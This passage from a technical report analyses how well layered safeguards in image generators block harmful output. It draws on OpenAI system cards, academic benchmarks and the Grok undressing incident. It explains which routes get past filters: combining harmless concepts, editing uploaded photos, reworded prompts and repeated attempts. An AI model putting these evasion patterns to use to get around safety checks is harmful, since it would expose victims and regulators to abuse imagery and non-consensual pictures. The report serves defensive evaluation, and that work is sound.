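There are possible explanations besides selection. Thinking mode can add material from the web and produce several images from one prompt, so its images may be harder to judge. The reasoning model may also reword the request, and it is unclear from the card whether the prompt check runs on the original wording or the new one. A harmful request reworded in milder terms would be easier to miss, even if the original was no harder to detect.

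The repeated runs also limit the measurement. The first run in thinking mode gave too few unsafe images to measure recall accurately, so OpenAI ran the same prompts again. One prompt can account for several of the 464 images, so a few difficult prompts could strongly affect the miss rate. The total is about 2.2 times the size of the original set, and the card doesn't explain how the additional generations were spread across the prompts.

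OpenAI could test the selection explanation with records it should already have, by checking whether the prompts that got past every defence in thinking mode also did so in instant mode. If most of them did, selection is probably the main cause. If most did not, thinking mode is causing additional failures.

### How long a persistent user lasts

The two modes have nearly the same unsafe rate per request, but they would perform differently against someone who keeps trying. This difference matters because a company can act against an account as well as an image. OpenAI uses automated detection and human review to look for patterns of biological misuse, and sometimes suspends the account. For requests that sexualise children, Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes measures from November 2026 that remove the conversation and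 pause the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account and a report to the police.

Suppose a service suspended an account at the first blocked request, which is stricter than anything OpenAI describes. Suppose also that every attempt had the same chances as a prompt in OpenAI's test. Safe pictures don't end the attempts, so what matters is whether an unsafe picture or a block comes first:

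$$P(\text{unsafe image before first block})=\frac{\text{missed}}{\text{missed}+\text{caught}}$$

This is 27/685 (3.9%) in instant mode and 58/464 (12.5%) in thinking mode. If the service waited for a third block, the chances would rise to about 11% and 33%. The real figures would be lower if the system also blocked requests that would have produced safe pictures, since those blocks would count against the user too, and higher if users learned from each refusal.

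The conditional miss rate matters for enforcement even when the overall unsafe rate stays the same, because in thinking mode a larger share of unsafe attempts produces no blocked request for anyone to notice.

### Results by type of harm

For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported results by type of harm for two models, Sunburst and Flare, and reran Images 2.0 as a baseline. The share that got past blocking is the number of unsafe images that would have reached the user, divided by that number plus the number of blocked requests. For each category, the table lists this share and the share of all Sunburst prompts that ended in an unsafe image.

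| Category | Sunburst, unsafe image shown | Sunburst, past blocking | Flare, past blocking | Images 2.0, past blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Political | 0.35% | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 4% | 14% | 10% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 6% | 11% | 10% |
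| Other | 1.64% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.86% | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| All prompts | 1.09% | 5% | 7% | 7% |

On all three models, blocking stopped almost all sexual content but let through at least a fifth of wrongdoing content. This difference is not visible in overall averages. On Sunburst, only 10.4% of sexual prompts produced a safe image, compared with 86.9% of wrongdoing prompts, yet wrongdoing prompts were more than five times as likely to deliver an unsafe image to the user.

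The samples are small. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts in each category, but the smallest counts that fit its percentages for Sunburst are 1 miss in 173 sexual cases and 7 misses in 32 wrongdoing cases. With these counts, the true miss rate at 95% confidence could be from about 9% to 40% for wrongdoing and as high as 3% for sexual content. These ranges don't overlap, so the gap between the two categories is unlikely to be due to chance. The result for extremism is much less informative, because as few as 39 prompts would fit the percentages.

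The share of prompts that ended in an unsafe image fell by a third, from 1.64% with Images 2.0 to 1.09% with Sunburst, but OpenAI found that neither this nor any other difference in unsafe images shown was statistically significant. If the tests of the two models were independent, OpenAI would need roughly 7,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size. Running both models on the same prompts, as OpenAI did, could reduce that number.

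Sunburst also gave safe images for significantly more prompts (77.0%, up from 75.2%), and the stack blocked significantly fewer (21.9%, down from 23.1%). The new model therefore seems to need blocking slightly less often.

These shares describe the whole stack, not the output filter alone. OpenAI counts a prompt as an "unsafe generation blocked" if the stack stopped it and no image appeared, so the count could include requests that would have produced a harmless picture. Including them would make the share that got past blocking look too low, particularly for sexual content, where the stack blocks 89.1% of Sunburst's prompts. Without results for harmless sexual-health or art requests, it's hard to say how much of this success comes from strict blocking.

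The rates in the cards also do not form a single trend. OpenAI measured an unsafe rate of 0.87% for Images 2.0 in April and 1.64% in September. A change in the prompts, grading or safeguards could explain the increase. By April, OpenAI had also switched from matching images against a list of forbidden categories to judging the risk of a harmful outcome, so rates from 2025 and 2026 may not measure the same thing.

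OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026, so the September results apply to the previous version. The new version can also make animated GIFs. A filter that samples individual frames could miss content conveyed only by movement, so results for still images may not apply to GIFs.

### Detecting sexual abuse of children

OpenAI treats child sexual abuse material separately, with several detectors. For the GPT-4o image generator, it used Safer, a service from the child-safety organisation Thorn, to compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. A Thorn classifier checked uploads and generated images for new material, and another classifier checked for sexual content involving minors.

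Fingerprints can only match known images, so classifiers matter most for newly generated ones. OpenAI (2026) published a model card on 16 November for a new classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM), called the CSAM Image Classifier. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main reporting system in the United States, gave OpenAI access to data from past cases for training and testing.

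Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlight the model card's results by race. The main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups.

If the test images resemble what services receive, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Other developers publish no comparable figures, so Rodriguez and colleagues don't conclude that OpenAI's classifier is worse than its rivals. They also point out that US racial categories don't measure appearance. Still, the gap in recall is large enough that a single figure would mislead anyone relying on the detector.

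A second detector would help most if it caught the images the first misses, but there are few to choose from. Tech Policy Press counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse material, and Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API make up the overwhelming majority of those that platforms disclose using. Services that use the same classifier will tend to miss the same images, so a picture moved from one service to another may face the same check twice.

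According to Business Standard, OpenAI's early internal tests found that the new classifier could cut the number of images needing human review by 48% compared with the company's existing system, while finding roughly as many abusive ones. The flagged images were therefore about twice as likely to contain abuse (1/0.52 is about 1.9). This is a gain for reviewers, but these results don't show how many abusive images both systems missed, or whether the two found the same ones.

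### Broad rules, narrow rules and missing rules

Some rules are easier to enforce than others. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o image generator, it banned all edits to photorealistic pictures of children. The classifier only had to decide whether the upload showed a child who looked real, not whether the edit was abusive. On OpenAI's test set, it recognised 97% of 1,113 such pictures and missed about 33. About a fifth of the pictures it labelled as photorealistic children were something else, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

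OpenAI has loosened its rules on public figures. It tried to prevent its earlier DALL·E models from producing any picture of them. With GPT-4o it allowed pictures of adult public figures, subject to its rules on violence, hate, sexual content and other harms, and let people opt out. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour describes a general shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. The new policy permits satire and news illustration that the old one blocked. It also makes detection harder, because recognising a politician's face is no longer enough to decide that an image should be blocked.

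When developers release a model's weights, users can delete the checks. Black Forest Labs combines layers in a way that OpenAI's cards don't describe. In its model card for FLUX.1 Kontext dev, an open-weight image editor from 2025, the company says it filtered the training data and then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress child abuse imagery and intimate pictures made without consent. This fine-tuning is unlearning in the sense used here. The company also supplies filters with the code, and its licence requires users to run filters or review the images by hand. It reports that outside testers found the model highly resistant, but gives no miss rates for the separate layers.

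*InGuard* tested FLUX.2-klein, a later model from the same company, without added defences. It produced far less pornography than two rival models from plain descriptions, but about as much as they did from adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts. Unlearning often leaves this pattern, though differences in training data could also produce it.

The best-known public failure of 2026 came around the turn of the year, when users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women so that they appeared in bikinis or undressed. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Ofcom, the United Kingdom's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Within days, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

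The opening of an investigation shows what a regulator suspects, but not which safeguards a company had. The announcement by X is more informative, because it implies that nothing had reliably blocked these edits before. It doesn't show whether xAI had no rule against them or had one that its checks failed to enforce. Another layer might have helped if the checks failed, but if there was no rule, every layer could have worked as designed and the pictures would still have appeared.

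## Kinds of unsafe content that several layers miss

In OpenAI's September test, blocking worked far better on sexual content than on wrongdoing. Nudity has a typical look, so developers can train a model to avoid it or a filter to recognise it. Many other harmful pictures look ordinary. The harm may come from how they combine things, information someone could misuse, who appears in them, a photograph the user uploaded, or what a symbol means to viewers. If every layer checks only for nudity or gore, all of them will miss these pictures.

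### Harmless parts that make a harmful picture

A picture of a country's flag used as a doormat can be a deliberate insult, even though flags and doormats are harmless on their own. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* tests such combinations. A language model proposed pairs of things that are harmless apart but offensive or threatening together, and the researchers kept 51 of them. They assembled 5,851 prompts that combine both things in a pair, 11,702 control prompts that ask for only one, and 500 prompts for harmless combinations. None of the prompts uses adversarial wording.

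Ten text-only models each generated one image per prompt. A classifier the researchers had trained then checked whether both things appeared and whether the image was unsafe. The overall unsafe rate is the share of images that show both things, multiplied by the share of those that are unsafe. The table gives results for four of the models.

| Model | Both things appear | Unsafe when both appear | Unsafe overall |
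|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 85.3% | 41.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 76.8% | 93.2% | 71.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.4% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 often leaves out one of the two things a prompt asks for, which is the main reason it looks much safer than FLUX.1. It drew the right thing for 83% of the control prompts, so it mostly struggles to combine things. On requests like these, models have become less safe as they got better at following instructions.

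FLUX.1's rate is inflated because the researchers kept only prompts for which FLUX.1 had already produced the intended image. But they didn't use Stable Diffusion 3.5 or CogView4, another recent model, to select prompts, and these models still produced unsafe images 91% and 92% of the time.

The judge is a bigger concern because its ratings correlated well with human ratings on the pairs in its training data (0.83) but only moderately on new combinations (0.49). It may have learned to treat any image containing both things as unsafe. The audit also counts scenes of mass disaster, which many services would allow, as harmful. The figures are therefore better evidence of how often models draw these combinations than of how much harm results.

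The researchers tested existing filters on the FLUX.1 pictures. They don't report false-alarm rates, so the last column gives the rates implied by their other figures.

| Filter | What it checks | Unsafe cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | picture | 0% | 0% |
| MultiHeaded | picture | 21.5% | about 1% |
| LlavaGuard | picture | 46.9% | about 1% |
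| Q16 | picture | 52.9% | about 1% |
| NSFW-T | prompt | 83.1% | about 35% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | both | 92.1% | about 35% |

Stable Diffusion's filter caught none of the combined pictures, which isn't surprising. The filter relies on CLIP's embedding space, where the combined pictures lay near pictures of their separate halves and not necessarily near descriptions of harm.

NSFW-T, which checks the prompt, misses 16.9% of the unsafe cases, and Q16, which checks the image, misses 47.1%. Only 7.9% get past both, close to the 8.0% expected if their misses were independent. This suggests that prompt and image checks can complement each other even on this difficult material. But NSFW-T also flags more than a third of the harmless combinations, so much of its success may come from flagging too readily.

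Training filters on such combinations helps, though less with combinations they haven't seen. MultiHeaded's recall rose from 21% to 91% on pairs from its training data, but only to 68% on new pairs. Judging by its F1 score in the second test, about half the pictures it flagged were harmless.

Unlearning helped less. On Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers tried to remove the ten pairs with the most prompts. The unsafe rate fell from 77% to 60% with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), 61% with Unified Concept Editing and 55% with KSCU, the best method in the test. Negative prompting, a form of concept editing that steers the model away from a written description, lowered it to 66%. With these four methods, 85% to 90% of the pictures that still showed both things in a pair were unsafe, so most of the improvement came from pictures that left out at least one of them.

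They also made the model worse at drawing unrelated things, which the original got right 89% of the time, compared with 70% to 72% after any of the four. A developer who wants to prevent the insulting doormat has no good concept to remove, because people have legitimate reasons to draw both flags and doormats.

### Information that someone could use

A diagram can be dangerous because of the information in its labels. For Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, including biological toxins. A bioweapons expert then reviewed the results and found that, in limited cases, they were accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI doesn't report how many pictures the expert reviewed or how many were accurate.

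Methods designed for nudity or gore do little against dangerous diagrams, because these can have the same boxes, arrows and lettering as a page from a school textbook. An unlearning method that trains on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures would have to learn the difference from a few words or numbers. Even if it succeeded, the reasoning model in the thinking mode of Images 2.0 could find the removed facts on the web and supply them to the image model.

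Concept editing can steer a model away from words associated with weapons, but a technical request may use none of them. Steering it away from biology in general would also degrade ordinary teaching material.

An output filter can help if it can interpret the picture and its subject matter. It also has to assess whether the information would work, since a fluent but wrong infographic is much less useful to someone planning harm. *FVH-Bench* showed that the performance of general detectors varies widely on pictures of this broad type.

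OpenAI responded by writing an image version of its biological-risk policy. A safety reasoning model applies it to everything that enters or leaves the Images 2.0 generator. OpenAI tested this check on 772 images in the risk category and describes its recall and precision as comparable to those of its text checks, but gives no figures. That sample is large enough to measure a recall of 95% to within about 1.5 percentage points. Precision also depends on how many harmless images the test includes, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

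### Who is shown, and whether they agreed

Removing a celebrity from an image model is fairly easy. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared ten removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using separate test sets for celebrities, nudity and other harmful content. Several methods, including ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), removed a single celebrity almost completely. But on harmful content other than nudity, a detector still flagged about 55% of the images from ESD. Content such as violence is probably harder to remove because people can describe it in many ways, while a celebrity is identified by name.

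Concept editing is harder when many people must be removed at once. When there were more than 50 celebrities or fictional characters to remove, SLD and negative prompting reduced how often they appeared by 20% or less. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, because both methods have to fit every name into a single prompt. Unlearning methods that calculate new weights directly did best on long lists of names.

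Unlearning can't protect most private individuals in this way, because the model can't generate their faces from their names. The faces usually come from an uploaded photograph instead. Erasing every politician from the model would also prevent satire and news illustration.

Images made without the subject's consent are even harder to catch. No filter can detect the lack of consent from the pixels, because a picture of a woman can be identical whether or not she agreed to it. Unlearning and concept editing don't have this information either, so adding more layers of the same kind won't help.

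A service could ask for proof that the person shown agreed, or apply a rule that doesn't depend on consent, such as X's announced block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. This rule prevents some pictures that the people in them would have accepted, but the system only has to recognise a real person and a type of clothing.

Such a rule is easier to enforce when the user uploads the photograph than after generation, because the finished picture may not show whether its face belongs to a real person. OpenAI warns that the greater realism of Images 2.0 could make deepfakes more convincing without safeguards, but it gives no separate miss rate for pictures of real people.

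### Harm that enters through an uploaded picture

Most unlearning methods change how a model responds to a concept's name. If a user uploads a picture that already contains the concept and asks for a brighter background, the name never appears in the request, so the unlearning may not affect the output.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, address this by changing the model's unprompted prediction as well. ACE trains that prediction to move towards the forbidden concept $c$, with the target

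$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)+\eta\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\big)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the original model and $\eta$ sets the strength. This seems backwards, but classifier-free guidance moves the picture away from the unprompted prediction. For a user's prompt $c_{\text{in}}$ and guidance scale $s_g$, the result is approximately

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)+s_g\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{in}})-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\big)-\eta\,(s_g-1)\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\big)$$

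When the scale is above 1, the last term pushes against the concept whatever the prompt contains. Suppose the original model predicts 0.20 for some element with no prompt, 0.22 with the edit request and 0.25 with the forbidden concept. At a scale of 8, ordinary guidance gives 0.36. With $\eta=1$, ACE gives 0.20 + 8 × 0.02 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.01.

This correction is much the same as the one SLD subtracts while the model runs, but ACE puts it in the weights. It wouldn't benefit few-step models that make only the prompted prediction.

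Wang and colleagues tested ten cartoon characters, erasing each from its own copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how closely the pictures matched the erased character's name, so lower scores are better. Requests to the editing tool LEDITS++ were short texts naming an item to add, while requests to MasaCtrl, another editing tool, included the character's name.

| Method | New pictures | Edits with LEDITS++ | Edits with MasaCtrl |
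|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.301 | 0.308 | 0.312 |
| ESD | 0.227 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.166 | 0.310 | 0.245 |
| ACE | 0.175 | 0.274 | 0.196 |

ESD and AdvUnlearn made the character less recognisable in new pictures but had almost no effect on edits with LEDITS++. They worked better with MasaCtrl, as would be expected if the defences are triggered by the character's name, though the two editing tools also work differently. With LEDITS++, the AdvUnlearn model scored 0.011 on a measure of visible change, compared with 0.063 for the undefended model. Its failure is therefore less serious, because users mostly got their own picture back.

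The results were different when the edit introduced the harm. Wang and colleagues took 200 generated pictures of people and edited each with 20 texts, some of which asked for nudity. NudeNet made 30 detections per 100 pictures before any editing, perhaps because it also counts exposed bellies, armpits and feet. Editing raised this to 81 with no defence, 56 with an unlearning method called SPM, 40 with ACE and 38 with AdvUnlearn. ACE and AdvUnlearn prevented more than 80% of the increase seen with no defence. AdvUnlearn probably did well here because many of the edit texts described what it had unlearned.

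More recent methods haven't removed the general weakness. *VisualErase* (2026) notes that even robust erasure methods rely on prompts or embeddings linked to the concept, and that attacks that use no text can bring the concept back.

Commercial services add their own checks, but these also respond more to text than to pictures. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* paired each of its safe and unsafe pictures with nine general instructions. Three were neutral, such as changing the brightness, three were requests to hide sensitive content, and three were requests for something harmful. The table shows the share of requests that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT-image-1-mini each refused.

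| Picture and instruction | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Safe picture, neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Unsafe picture, neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Unsafe picture, hide sensitive content | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Safe picture, harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Unsafe picture, harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% |

An unsafe picture raised the refusal rate by only 14 to 16 percentage points when the instruction was neutral, and made almost no difference when the instruction was harmful. Both systems also refused about a fifth of the requests to hide sensitive parts of an unsafe picture, even though hiding them would have made the picture safer.

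The researchers count refusing to brighten a violent photograph as the better response, but acknowledge that this is debatable. The violence is already in the photograph, and the user may be a journalist. They recorded only whether each system refused, not whether the edited pictures were harmful. Both models are older than the systems OpenAI described in 2026, which check an uploaded photograph together with the request.

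Checking uploaded pictures doesn't help when each one is harmless and the harm comes from combining them. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* tested this with 510 cases for each of three methods. OpenAI's GPT-image-2 produced an unsafe combination in 84% of cases from text alone, 67% when it merged two harmless pictures, and 30% when it edited a picture of one thing to add the other. The rate for editing was lower mainly because both things appeared in only 41% of the results. Of the edited pictures that did show both, 73% were unsafe.

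### Symbols whose meaning depends on context

The swastika is a Nazi emblem, but it's also an ancient religious symbol in Hinduism, Buddhism and Jainism. Unlearning the shape would stop a model from using it in propaganda, and also from showing it on temples or in illustrations for history books. A word list or a filter's policy is easier to update than the model's weights, but the system still has to work out what the symbol means in each picture.

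Some hateful images use no recognised symbol and rely on a stereotype or a recent meme. In the audit of combined concepts, harassment and hate were among the categories that models handled worst, while sexual content and restricted goods fared somewhat better. These comparisons are based on only 3 pairs for harassment, 14 for hate and 5 for sexual content. The researchers themselves also judged the images, so the results reflect what a small group found offensive.

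*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* allows a more direct comparison, because the same system received the same instructions for every category. In the sexual category, OpenAI's model allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures and 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. In the hate category, it allowed 65.9% and 68.1%, respectively. Its average for safe pictures across all categories was 68.2%, so it treated hateful pictures much like safe ones.

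Written policies don't predict these results well. In the policies the researchers surveyed, OpenAI appears to prohibit certain political content, while Google's rules don't appear to address it. Yet OpenAI's model allowed 70.4% of edits to pictures labelled as unsafe political content, and Gemini allowed 34.8%.

Researchers sometimes deal with the difficulty by leaving such content out. Zhang and colleagues excluded political pictures from SafeEditor's training and from one of its tests. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) instead uses pictures with edited contexts to test whether image checks still work when the policy changes. The researchers had planned to make harmful versions of safe pictures, but couldn't because the editing tool didn't generate explicitly harmful images.

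Separate layers can also miss the same context-dependent content when one team chooses what the model should unlearn, what the steering should avoid and what the filter should block. A symbol the team doesn't know will be missing from all three lists. Better detectors wouldn't fix this, but reviewers from other countries and communities might notice the omission.

### What each layer can detect

In the table, "measured" means an experiment reported a result, though often for only one model or a related type of picture. "Inferred" means the answer follows from how the layer works, and "untested" means none of these studies measured it.

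| Kind of content | Unlearning | Concept editing | Output filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless things combined | Measured: best method cut unsafe images from 77% to 55% | Measured: negative prompting cut them from 77% to 66% | Measured: image filters caught 0–53% |
| Usable information | Untested | Untested | Measured: detectors caught 2–91% on *FVH-Bench*; no figures published for biology |
| Famous people | Measured: several methods remove a single name almost completely | Measured: weak with more than 50 names | Untested |
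| Lack of consent | Inferred: cannot detect it | Inferred: cannot detect it | Inferred: cannot detect it from pixels |
| Unsafe content already in an upload | Measured for cartoon characters: ESD had almost no effect, ACE some | Inferred: SLD may still react, but SAFREE has no unsafe words to remove | Untested separately: whole systems refused 22–24% of neutral edits |
| Symbols and stereotypes | Untested by category | Untested for symbols | Measured for hateful images in general: weak in older detectors |
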